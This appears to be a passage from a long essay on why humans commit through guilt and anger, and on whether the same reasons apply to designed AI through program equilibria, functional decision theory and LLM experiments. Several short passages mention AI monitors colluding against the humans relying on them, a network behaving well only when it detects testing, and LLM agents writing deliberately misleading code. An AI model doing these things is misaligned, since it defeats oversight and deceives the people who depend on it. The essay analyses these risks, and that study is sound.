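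These results show that altruism can spread if the penalty for using rules is large enough, but not that the penalty was that large in reality. In most experiments, DiGiovanni and colleagues set it at roughly the lowest level that made optimisers win, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for optimising. They admit that this may look unrealistic, but argue that a person develops the ability to optimise once, while they have to learn each rule separately and recognise when to apply it. They also note that their simulation suits learning within a lifetime better than genetic inheritance.

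The extra thinking it requires also weakens the secret handshake, in which newcomers copy the residents but cooperate fully with each other. A newcomer must recognise each partner and choose her action to match, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that thinking reduces her payoff more than it reduces an ordinary optimiser's. Among people who always put in 2/3, her payoff is at most 0.444 before this reduction, so she falls behind while she is rare. If the reduction is 0.001, she gains overall only when newcomers like her make up at least 1.8% of the population, since each meeting between two of them adds 0.056 to her payoff. A small group whose members often met each other could pass that threshold. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their result for a single game and only conjecture that it extends to several.

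This is the most developed of the six reasons, but it compares a motive with a list of habits rather than with a better decision procedure. A person with an updateless policy also needs only one rule for all games. He could work out that 0.730 and 0.438 are the best amounts to be known for, and earn 0.3104. The altruist would beat him only if this extra work reduced his payoff by more than 0.0014. That is plausible, because he has to predict how people would respond to every policy he might have, but the model doesn't include such a person.

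### Guilt about whole groups of acts

A motive that covers many situations will sometimes be wrong. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, ask how a society would use guilt if it wanted to maximise total welfare. In their model, an act is desirable if the person who does it gains more than others lose. If a society could set a separate amount of guilt for every act, it would attach guilt only to undesirable acts that guilt could prevent, and just enough to prevent them, so nobody would ever feel guilty.

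They argue that, in practice, guilt has to cover whole groups of acts, such as all lies. Suppose people face three kinds of opportunity to lie.

| Lie | Opportunities out of ten | Liar gains | Others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Kind | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Desperate | 1 | 20 | 10 |

Guilt tailored to each lie would prevent the self-serving ones and allow the rest, which gives a total welfare of 3 + 10 = 13. If all lies carry the same guilt, the best level is 2. That much guilt prevents the self-serving lies, but it also prevents the kind ones, and the desperate liar feels guilty about a lie that did more good than harm. Total welfare is then 20 − 10 − 2 = 8, which is still much better than the −11 that would result from no guilt.

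If guilt attaches to broad categories of acts, that could explain why people feel guilty even when nobody could find out what they did. Guilt about cheating in general may have been an advantage even though it is useless in some cases. But Kaplow and Shavell aim to maximise welfare, while selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. They call their analysis preliminary and speculative in important respects, and they don't claim firm knowledge of how much guilt people can feel or what it takes to instil it. They also say their conclusions would be much the same if morality were a separate process in the brain that overrides ordinary wants, as long as its strength could vary. So broad categories explain why commitment is crude, but they don't explain why it takes the form of a feeling.

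### Mutations can strengthen a feeling

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can build in knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, those whose diet works out best leave more offspring, even if nobody knows about vitamin A. To build in that knowledge, mutations would have to produce a brain that represents the vitamin, its effects on the body and how those effects influence reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of what is known about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

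The same argument could apply to guilt. Suppose the extra gain from betraying a partner varies evenly between 0 and 2 between deals. Each increase of 0.1 in the strength of guilt then prevents another 5% of betrayals. Slightly stronger guilt makes people slightly more trustworthy, so selection can reach the best level in small steps. This also helps with a problem in the original trust game, where weak guilt changes nothing because the temptation is always 1.

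It is harder to see how an updateless policy could begin in small steps. A person has to imagine the rules he might follow, predict how others would respond to each, choose the best and then keep to it. Someone who can do only some of this may get none of the benefit. Evolutionary theorists call creatures that would need a large, lucky change all at once "hopeful monsters", and Samuelson and Swinkels see not requiring any as an advantage of their theory.

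Feelings probably also evolved before reasoning. In a survey of the biological basis of economic behaviour, Robson (2001) cites research linking emotion and motivation to the limbic system, a set of structures deep in the brain. He contrasts it with the frontal lobes, which help to control behaviour and have grown more recently. As a speculative example, if ancestral animals already felt distress when they harmed their young, a mutation might have extended that distress to partners.

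Feelings were probably the easier route to commitment, but human language gives us good reason to doubt that selection was unable to produce a better decision procedure. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that people seem to be born with a basic knowledge of grammar, which is abstract and takes a couple of dozen pages to describe. The rule "Do what you would have wanted to promise" is much shorter, although it may be harder to carry out than to state. Some changes in reasoning can also come in degrees, like the weight that *Homo moralis* gives to what would happen if everyone did the same.

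### Guilt comes now and a bad reputation comes later

Cheating usually brings its reward immediately, while the loss comes later, if others find out. A patient selfish person would often be honest just to protect his reputation. In *Passions Within Reason*, Frank argued that people are too impatient for this to work reliably, and that guilt helps because they feel it at the moment of temptation.

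The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes experiments in which pigeons pecked at two keys that delivered grain after different delays. The birds pecked each key in inverse proportion to its delay, so they pecked twice as often at a key with half the delay. Psychologists call this pattern the matching law.

If people value a reward at its size divided by its delay, they will change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose a merchant can cheat a customer and gain 3 in four days, or deal honestly and get a repeat order worth 6 in ten days.

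| When he considers it | Cheating | Honesty | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days earlier | 3/14 = 0.21 | 6/20 = 0.30 | Honesty |
| When he has to choose | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 | Cheating |
| When he has to choose, with guilt worth 1.5 | 1.5/4 = 0.38 | 6/10 = 0.60 | Honesty |

The merchant sincerely planned to be honest, and honesty was materially better for him, but without guilt he would still have cheated. Guilt therefore leaves him materially better off even if nobody else can tell he feels it. Frank added that impatience makes a good reputation informative. If people who are honest only out of prudence often give in to temptation and get caught, someone with a long record of honesty probably has a conscience.

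The guilt might not have to be as bad as the merchant expects. Robson and Samuelson (2011) cite reports from psychologists that people routinely overestimate how much the results of their choices will affect how they feel. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, they argue that this error may solve a problem in designing creatures that must choose between present and future. If people also overestimate guilt, dreading it could keep them honest even when the guilt itself would be mild.

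If selection had made people more patient in general, it would have affected eating, fighting and everything else, and an animal that may die tomorrow has good reason to prefer food today. Guilt corrects impatience only where impatience does harm. But some impulsive cheating may have been an advantage. Jimenez Gomez (2023), in *Evolution of Self Control*, models a person who repeatedly chooses whether to cheat or respect a social norm. He proposes that limited self-control increases fitness because it makes people act on impulse where the gains are largest. In that case, selection wouldn't favour guilt strong enough to prevent every betrayal.

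Frank's argument also explains only the honesty that benefits a person later. It doesn't explain why a merchant would be honest with a stranger who will never return and can't tell anyone. That honesty requires a feeling that the stranger can see or one that is too crude to allow for exceptions. Resolute choice would solve the merchant's problem just as well, if he could stick to the plan he made ten days earlier.

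### A feeling is hard to argue with

A resolute owner who has planned to punish thieves has to keep to his plan after a theft, even though punishing will leave him with 3 instead of 6. The argument for letting the thief go is easy to understand, and he can reconsider it every day. If he has a 10% chance of giving in each day, the chance that he still means to punish after ten days is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Thieves stay away only if the chance of punishment is above one half, so if punishment takes ten days to arrange, thieves who know this will steal. An angry owner, by contrast, already knows that punishing will leave him worse off and wants to do it anyway.

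A reviewer in The New York Review of Books saw a paradox in Frank's claim that calculating, selfish people would do much worse than impulsive and emotional ones. This is a real problem for someone who tries to commit himself by calculating. If he stays angry only because anger benefits him, he has reason to calm down as soon as it stops benefiting him. Someone who is simply angry has no such reason, because he isn't punishing the thief to serve his long-term interest. He doesn't have to know that selection favoured his anger for its effects.

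Some urges resist argument. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people can control their blinking to some extent, but not for more than a few seconds. They explain this with a model in which a person estimates how much an act will improve his chance of success. The true improvement averages *a* + *b* times his estimate, where *b* measures how informative the estimate is. If a success is worth 1, the best strength for the urge is *a*/*b*. When *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the urge should be worth 0.2, and a strong enough estimate can outweigh it. When *b* is only 0.05, the urge should be worth 2, which no estimate can outweigh because a probability can't change by more than 1. Selection therefore favours irresistible urges where a person's judgement is a poor guide.

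Judgement may be a poor guide during a quarrel or a temptation, but that is conjecture. Anger and guilt are also much easier to resist than the urge to blink. In Dufwenberg and his colleagues' experiment, many responders didn't carry out their threats. Anger fades, and people are good at finding excuses for what they want to do. A merchant may talk himself out of guilt as easily as out of a plan by telling himself that his customer can afford the loss.

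A feeling that resisted every argument would be dangerous too, since the owner should stop being angry if he learns that his neighbour took the goods by mistake. A perfect reasoner with an updateless policy could allow for such mistakes and otherwise reach the same conclusion each time he reconsidered. Persistence therefore gives feelings an advantage only over reasoners who sometimes talk themselves into the wrong answer.

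### Tastes carry information from ancestors

Economists use the term *principal-agent problem* for situations in which one party relies on another who knows different things. For example, the owner of a firm knows what profit she wants, while the manager knows what happens in the workshop. She lets him make the decisions but designs his pay so that he wants the same results she does. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner and the individual to the manager. Evolution has no intentions, but inherited tastes reflect what worked for many generations of ancestors. The individual knows local facts, such as where to find food this week.

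Robson and Robalino illustrate the value of inherited tastes with two options. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. A person with no inherited preference tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they did equally well. He chooses A only two thirds of the time, because a single trial is often misleading. He averages 1.56 offspring, while someone born with a taste for A always chooses it and averages 1.67. If the two types start out equally common, this difference makes the second type about twice as common as the first after ten generations.

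Robson made a related argument in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). In his model, people inherit how much to value each outcome and learn how likely it is.

Samuelson and Swinkels show how a taste can correct a person's mistakes. Suppose someone can eat some food or leave it. If he eats it, his chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he knows exactly what it is. If he leaves it, his chance of success is 1/3, but his impression of that chance tells him nothing about it and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

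| What guides him | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| His own estimates | 50.0% |
| His own estimates and a liking for the food | 52.5% |
| Perfect knowledge | 55.6% |

The best liking for the food is worth one third as much to him as success. It sometimes makes him eat when he shouldn't, but more often it stops him from leaving food he should eat. Perfect knowledge would be better still, and the liking partly makes up for his lack of it.

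Which preferences work best can also depend on what is in front of a person. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people could judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well, but not the chance of a famine next year. The best design is therefore someone who moderately enjoys steak but hates to leave one uneaten. He eats available food even if he thinks he doesn't need it, but stays at home when hunting looks dangerous.

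A person deciding whether to cheat can similarly see what he would gain today, but he may never learn which partners would avoid him because of it. Ancestors who disliked cheating kept more of those partners, so their descendants could inherit the dislike and benefit from it without understanding why it helped.

This extension to honesty is reasonable, but the models don't establish it. Robson and Robalino's two options and Samuelson and Swinkels's steak don't respond to the person choosing them, whereas people deciding whether to trust or steal from someone do respond to that person. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that people interpret all evidence with the same rule. They say the problem becomes trivial without this assumption, because a person who wanted only offspring and reasoned perfectly would do best. People are unlikely to have a perfect rule for every situation, but the result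 depends on how far they fall short. Inherited tastes can also be out of date, so a dislike of cheating that suited a small band may not suit a city of strangers.

### Which reasons would apply to a perfect reasoner?

Some of the six reasons concern other players, some come from the limits of human minds, and others come from the history of selection. The evidence for them also differs.

| Reason | Origin | Modelled | Measured | Conjecture |
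|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings are visible | Other players | Visible commitments can spread | Strangers predict cooperation somewhat better than chance | Feelings are easier to read than procedures |
| One motive covers many situations | Limited minds | One weight beats many rules if rules cost enough | Neither cost | Rules did cost enough |
| Mutations can strengthen feelings | History of selection | Small steps lead to the best taste | Little directly | A better procedure was out of reach |
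| Guilt comes early | Limited minds | A limit on self-control can be an advantage | Animals favour early rewards | Guilt evolved to correct impatience |
| Feelings resist argument | Limited minds | Urges should be strong where judgement is poor | Many threats go unpunished | Anger outlasts a resolution |
| Tastes carry ancestral information | History of selection | Inherited tastes beat a single trial | Little directly | Honesty and revenge work like food |

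For a perfect reasoner, feelings would have an advantage over a decision procedure only if others could see them more easily. His promises and threats help him only if others believe he won't reconsider them. If others could see how he decides, his procedure would convince them as well as feelings would. Human faces may show feelings more readily than procedures, but that would be because of how human bodies work.

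The other five reasons would not apply to someone who could think without effort or error, wasn't impatient, and knew everything his ancestors' experience could teach him. They suggest that feelings were the easier solution for creatures like human ancestors, not that wanting to keep a promise is better in principle than having a policy of keeping it.

Selection may have started with feelings because they were easy to adjust, but that doesn't fully explain why they are still so important now that people can reason about policies and make long-term plans. Reasoning hasn't replaced guilt and anger partly because thinking takes time and effort, and because people are impatient and tempted to reconsider their plans.

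Samuelson warns that it is easy to build an evolutionary model of almost any behaviour, so having six explanations doesn't make the conclusion six times as secure. But the six explanations lead to different predictions. If guilt mainly corrects impatience, delaying the reward for cheating should make people who feel little guilt behave much more like everyone else. If feelings matter because they resist argument, a week to think should weaken a calm decision to punish more than it weakens a grudge. And if the burden of having separate rules matters most, people should make finer distinctions among the kinds of deal they face every day than among those they rarely meet.

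## Do the same reasons hold for a designed AI?

A designed AI could lack the human weaknesses that made guilt and anger useful, but it would still need people or other AI systems to believe its promises and threats. Whether they can believe them depends on how the AI works. A programmer can read a short program written by hand to see what it will do. But a neural network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights, and someone who has all the weights may still be unable to predict what the network will do.

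### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two partners in Frank's joint venture each hand in a program to act for them. Each program receives the other's source code, then deals honestly or cheats. Moshe Tennenholtz, who analysed such games in 2004, called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by handing in a different one.

CliqueBot is the simplest cooperative example. It deals honestly if the other program's code matches its own letter for letter, and cheats otherwise. Two CliqueBots are honest with each other, so their owners earn 4 each. If one owner submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot cheats and the owner who switched earns at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

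Both owners can be entirely selfish. Each would still prefer the 6 from cheating an honest partner to the 4 from honesty, and neither program contains anything like guilt. The commitment comes from the code, which the other program reads before it acts. The procedure changes but the motives don't, which is a way of creating commitment that evolution seems not to have used.

Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs can enforce a very wide range of outcomes, unfair ones as well as fair ones. Roughly, they can support any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold him to. In the joint venture that minimum is 2. One program could therefore cheat half the time against a partner who is always honest, and every time against a partner who does anything else. Always being honest gives the partner 2 and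 the program's owner 5, and the partner can't get more than 2 by resisting.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it requires an exact match. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will cheat each other. Renaming one variable is enough to reduce each owner's payoff from 4 to 2.

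A more tolerant program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will be honest with it, and cheats if it finds none. When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's proof before it can finish its own. Logicians have used Löb's theorem to show that both searches succeed if the programs may consider long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also analyzes what happens when this program meets one that is honest unless it can prove that the other will cheat. The first program cheats and the second is honest, however long the proofs they may consider. But proofs are of little use against a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about what the network will do.

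A program can instead run the other program and see how it behaves. If two programs each began by running the other, neither would finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that is honest without checking in a small fraction ε of cases, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. If ε is 5%, two such programs go through 19 simulations on average before one is honest without checking. Every program in the chain then copies that honesty, so both owners earn 4. A program that always cheats finds an honest partner only 5% of the time and averages 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.2. Differences in wording no longer matter, because the program responds only to behaviour.

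This method fails with three players. If each program ran both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the number would grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program act as if it were at some round of a repeated game. A random sequence determines how many rounds have already passed, and the program simulates the others only at earlier rounds, so every chain of simulations ends.

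If the players' programs all share the same random sequence, they can support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Without a shared sequence, they can't always do so. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One can try to run off with 14, and the other two can limit everyone to 9 by both hiring a lawyer. When each program has its own random numbers, the two honest pirates can't reliably punish at the same moment, or when the third defects. A pirate who defects three quarters of the time then averages more than 10.6 pieces, so full cooperation isn't stable.

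Their version of the trust game shows how precisely a program can set a commitment. A truster can keep $3 or send it to be doubled, and the trustee then returns either $4 or $2. In one equilibrium, the truster sends the money and the trustee's program returns $4 about half the time. Each player averages about $3, whereas a trustee who always returned $4 would keep only $2. The selfish trustee commits to only as much honesty as he needs to get the money, which a person with a conscience could hardly do by adjusting his guilt.

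### A decision theory that does without binding

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If someone has predicted the agent by working out the same function, the choice of output affects both the prediction and the act.

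In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so a person who considers only what his choice can still change keeps the money. A person who follows functional decision theory pays. A man who would pay has a 99% chance of getting the ride and losing $1,000, and a 1% chance of being left to die, so he loses $10,990 on average. A man who wouldn't pay has a 99% chance of being left to die, so he loses $990,000 on average.

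Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such an agent can get these benefits without a contract or a change in what it wants. It would honour trust in the trust game for the same reason it pays the driver. The theory is closely related to the updateless policy, and an AI that followed it consistently wouldn't be tempted to reconsider.

The main objection is that the driver must still be able to tell whether the man would pay. His advantage depends entirely on her 99% accuracy. If she decided by tossing a coin, a man who would pay would be rescued no more often than one who wouldn't, and he would be $1,000 poorer each time he was rescued. The theory prescribes how to act when others can predict the agent, but it doesn't make the agent predictable.

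An agent that follows functional decision theory would betray someone whose trust had no connection with its decision, as an updateless trustee would, but a person with a conscience would not. So someone who can't examine the agent's procedure shouldn't rely on the agent merely because its makers truthfully say it follows this theory. She needs some way to detect how it will treat her, and the agent must know that she has one.

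Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They suppose that each program receives only partial information about the other, such as some test results. A player has *undetectable deviations* if he can always swap his program for one that takes any action he likes but looks the same to the other player. If both players can do this, the stable outcomes in which neither randomises are exactly those of the original game without programs. In the joint venture, both players therefore cheat, as people do when their preferences are hidden.

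Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information each of eight programs had about which of the others it faced. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty that this information removed. Each program cooperated only if it was likely enough to be facing programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them. At a required probability of 80%, all the programs defected when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. At a required probability of 50%, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about source code. When the programs required certainty, cooperation needed complete transparency.

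The jump is sharp partly because each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed level of confidence. The experiment also used only eight short programs. But it shows that commitment doesn't always need perfect verification, and that a small improvement in what agents know about each other can switch them from defecting to cooperating.

Cooperation between agents isn't always good for others. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety methods in which one AI checks or argues against another. Two AIs in that position may each be tempted to report the other, and if both keep quiet, they have colluded against the people relying on them. For those people, better commitment between the AIs would make the problem worse.

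### What others can see of a trained network

A trained network is harder to verify than these programs. Simulation is more promising than proof, because one can run a network without understanding it. But the simulated programs in Cooper and colleagues' scheme can't detect that they are in a simulation, whereas a capable network might detect that it is being tested. It could then behave well in every test and differently in a real deal, which would make it a mimic in Frank's sense. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter this only if the agent can't distinguish the real situation from a test.

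A network could also write a short program to act for it and let others read the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies.

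That accuracy would be enough for honest trustees to do better than dishonest ones in the original trust game. If trusters judge 85% of both kinds correctly, an honest trustee averages 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.85 and a dishonest one averages 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3. With the skill that people show after a short talk, the dishonest trustee came out ahead. However, nobody wrote these 239 strategies to fool a reader, and someone writing a dishonest program would have a strong reason to.

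In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They played ten matches, and after each one, both agents could study the other's last program and rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

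Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over from any starting mixture. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not ensure it. The programs relied on reading each other's code mainly in the first match. After that, they mostly adapted between matches to what they had seen the other do, which is closer to ordinary reciprocity than to commitment.

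People had attempted such contests before language models, with poor results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Glass therefore replaced the code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player at a time controls 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model makes that choice by reading the other player's strategy and then applying the controlling player's own.

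"Mirror," which shares with anyone who would share with it, beat the eight other strategies. Under Glass's scoring, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before, Mirror got about 59 points, always sharing got 48, and always taking got 40. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking both fit its rule. In the model, it shared.

Writing policies in plain English avoids CliqueBot's problem, because the model can recognise the same policy in different words. But the model also carries out the written strategy, so no player can write one thing and do another. The tournament therefore tests how well readable policies do, but not whether an agent follows the policy it shows. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This makes the programs easier to read, but it also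 doesn't establish whether the agents follow them.

Two agents might also trust each other because they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation* (2026) describes experiments in which two language models are told what percentage of their decision-making is the same. In one version, the figure comes from their answers to test questions. An agent that reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would have grounds to cooperate with a near-copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same decision. The percentage is useful only if it predicts how the other agent will act in the game they are playing, and similar answers to test questions are weak evidence of that.

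### Does training work like selection?

Much of the training of current AI systems uses reinforcement learning, in which a designer chooses a reward, the system tries different actions, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. As in evolution, what spreads depends on results. A system that has come to value keeping its word may earn exactly the same reward as one that keeps its word because it has worked out that doing so brings reward, in which case the procedure favors neither.

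Computer scientists have for decades studied the related question of whether a learner does better if its goals differ from its designer's. David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) simulated creatures living among plants and predators. Each creature inherited two small networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose its actions and learned from those ratings. The creatures received no outside reward, but those that found food and avoided predators survived to reproduce. Populations that combined inherited ratings with learning tended to last longer than those that had only evolution or only learning.

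Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg (2010) deliberately separated what a creature wants from what counts as its success. They defined a creature's fitness, then searched many possible rewards for the one that led to the highest fitness. In one experiment, creatures had to open boxes to get food, and fitness depended only on eating, but the best reward made them like opening boxes. This helped even when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a creature's life, because the creature had already learned to open them by the time food appeared.

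Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explained such results by the learner's limits. Their creature searched for worms but could plan only a few steps ahead. It found more worms if it also liked visiting places it hadn't been to recently. If a worm is five steps away, a creature that plans three steps ahead has no reason to go anywhere unless it has a taste for unfamiliar places, while one that plans five steps ahead doesn't need the taste. In their experiments, the benefit of the altered reward shrank as the creature planned further ahead, and eventually disappeared.

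Later work has automated the search for useful rewards. In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh had a system learn an additional reward for itself while it learned its tasks, and this improved its performance on most of them.

These experiments support the idea that guilt partly makes up for impatience and poor foresight. They also suggest that this reason for guilt would weaken as an AI's planning improved. But worms and boxes don't respond to what a creature wants, so the experiments didn't test motives that help because of their effect on others.

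*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies a change of objective that works through its effect on another player. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, which means giving up 1 so that the other gets 2. Each player's strategy sets its probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. Occasionally a player considers a small random change to its strategy, and a selfish learner adopts the change if it would raise its own payoff. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and most of the rest ended with both defecting.

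McAvoy and colleagues compared this with a learner that cares about efficiency and fairness. It mostly adopts changes that raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when one player is well ahead. When only one player learned this way and the other stayed selfish, most pairs still ended up cooperating.

The process can start even when both players always defect. Their payoffs are then equal, so the fair-minded learner occasionally tries cooperating to raise the total, which lowers its own payoff a little. As it keeps adjusting, it may cooperate more often after the other player has cooperated. At some point, cooperating becomes profitable for the selfish player, who learns to do it. In another version of the game, mutual cooperation brings 3 each, but a lone defector gets 9 and the other player −1, so players who take turns defecting average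 4 each. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all in this game, whereas a pair with one fair-minded learner usually learned to take turns.

They also let the learning rules evolve. Selfish learning won when the rules changed about as quickly as the strategies, but it was unstable in many classic games when the rules changed more slowly. This makes sense because a fair-minded learner accepts a loss at first and benefits only after its partner has adapted.

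The selfish partner only has to detect that cooperation has started to benefit it. Because it doesn't have to see what the fair-minded learner wants, the result is encouraging for trained networks, whose objectives are hard to inspect, but only if they deal with each other repeatedly.

Better foresight might replace the fair-minded objective even here. McAvoy and colleagues' selfish learner judges each change as though its partner's strategy will stay the same. If it foresaw how its partner would adapt, it could offer the same conditional cooperation purely for its own benefit, or look for terms that favoured itself. Unlike the worm-hunting creature, it would need to predict another learner's behaviour, and it would gain by changing that behaviour.

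### An AI that cannot defect

A person who wants others to trust him could use an AI that cannot cheat. Ao and Wu (2026) combine this idea with the indirect evolutionary approach in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, human preferences evolve, while the AI systems only act for their users.

In Ao and Wu's numerical example, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. The rest are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. That is more than the 5 they could get by defecting, so they want to cooperate if their partner is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see what type anyone else is.

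Without AI, conditional cooperators who make up less than half the population can't rely on cooperating with each other. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. Conditional cooperators then do as well as everyone else, so selection doesn't change their share of the population.

Now each person chooses an AI to act for them. The *moral AI* can only cooperate, while the *unconstrained AI* can cooperate or defect. Each player sees which AI the other has chosen before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates with a user of the moral AI because she knows he will cooperate. She defects against another unconstrained AI, as she would have before.

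A conditional cooperator who chooses the moral AI therefore gets something worth 6 to her instead of 1 if she meets another conditional cooperator who uses the unconstrained AI, but 0 instead of 1 if she meets a selfish person. When nobody else uses the moral AI, it is worth choosing if 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, where *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, so *x* must be above 1/6. As more of them adopt it, fewer unconstrained users are left to win over, and adoption stops when the two choices are equally good. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because they could no longer exploit others.

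| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using moral AI | They earn on average | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earnings are material payoffs and leave out the extra 3. At 40%, the moral AI raises both types' earnings, but it raises selfish people's earnings more. Selection therefore reduces the share of conditional cooperators, and as they become rarer, fewer of them want the moral AI. Their share stops falling at one sixth of the population. By then, nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%.

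Ao and Wu call this self-liquidating. A selfish person can't fake the commitment, because choosing the moral AI stops him from defecting. This solves Frank's problem of mimics, but it doesn't protect honest people from those who openly decline to commit.

Ao and Wu test whether the result holds under three changes. In the first, people see each other's AI only some of the time. The moral AI then brings its users less cooperation, so they abandon it earlier. If people see the other's AI half the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population instead of one sixth, so poorer visibility leaves more conditional cooperators in the end. They prove this only when visibility is high enough, which in their example means that people see the other's AI more than one third of the time.

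In the second case, the moral AI sometimes fails to restrain its user. If it fails 20% of the time, others still expect cooperation often enough to cooperate in return, and the user occasionally gets to defect. This makes the AI more attractive, so conditional cooperators keep using it until their share has fallen to one seventh. A slightly unreliable constraint therefore lasts longer than a reliable one and does more damage to the preferences that support it.

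The third change lets people refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along because they can't find partners otherwise. Everyone earns 3, and selection stops working against conditional cooperators. However, other equilibria still favour selfish people. Suppose refusing a deal leaves both people with 0.5, less than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. If 10% of people are conditional cooperators who all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, they average 0.75, while selfish people deal with each other and average 0.95. Nobody in such a population would have used the moral AI in the basic model, so the right to refuse can also extend the harm to populations like this one.

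The moral AI is weak because it cooperates with everybody. CliqueBot and the simulation programs avoid this weakness by being honest only with partners who are honest in return. If people could choose an AI that cooperated with others of its kind and defected against unconstrained ones, a selfish person would gain by choosing it too once it was common, because he would get a payoff of 3 instead of 1 with its users. The model is therefore a strong argument against unconditional restraint, but a much weaker one against commitment by machines in general.

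Commitment also requires others to know what an AI can't do. Ao and Wu mention a proposed standard by which AI agents identify themselves with an "Agent Card", which lists their provider, version and capabilities but doesn't certify that they can't defect. Human preferences also change slowly, through inheritance or imitation, while people may replace an AI system within months. The erosion could be so slow that the technology changes before it matters.

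Delegating to an AI may also remove a restraint that human agents provide. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which machine agents were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. A human agent's conscience can protect third parties from an unscrupulous employer. A machine needs a substitute, either values learned in training or rules its user can't override.

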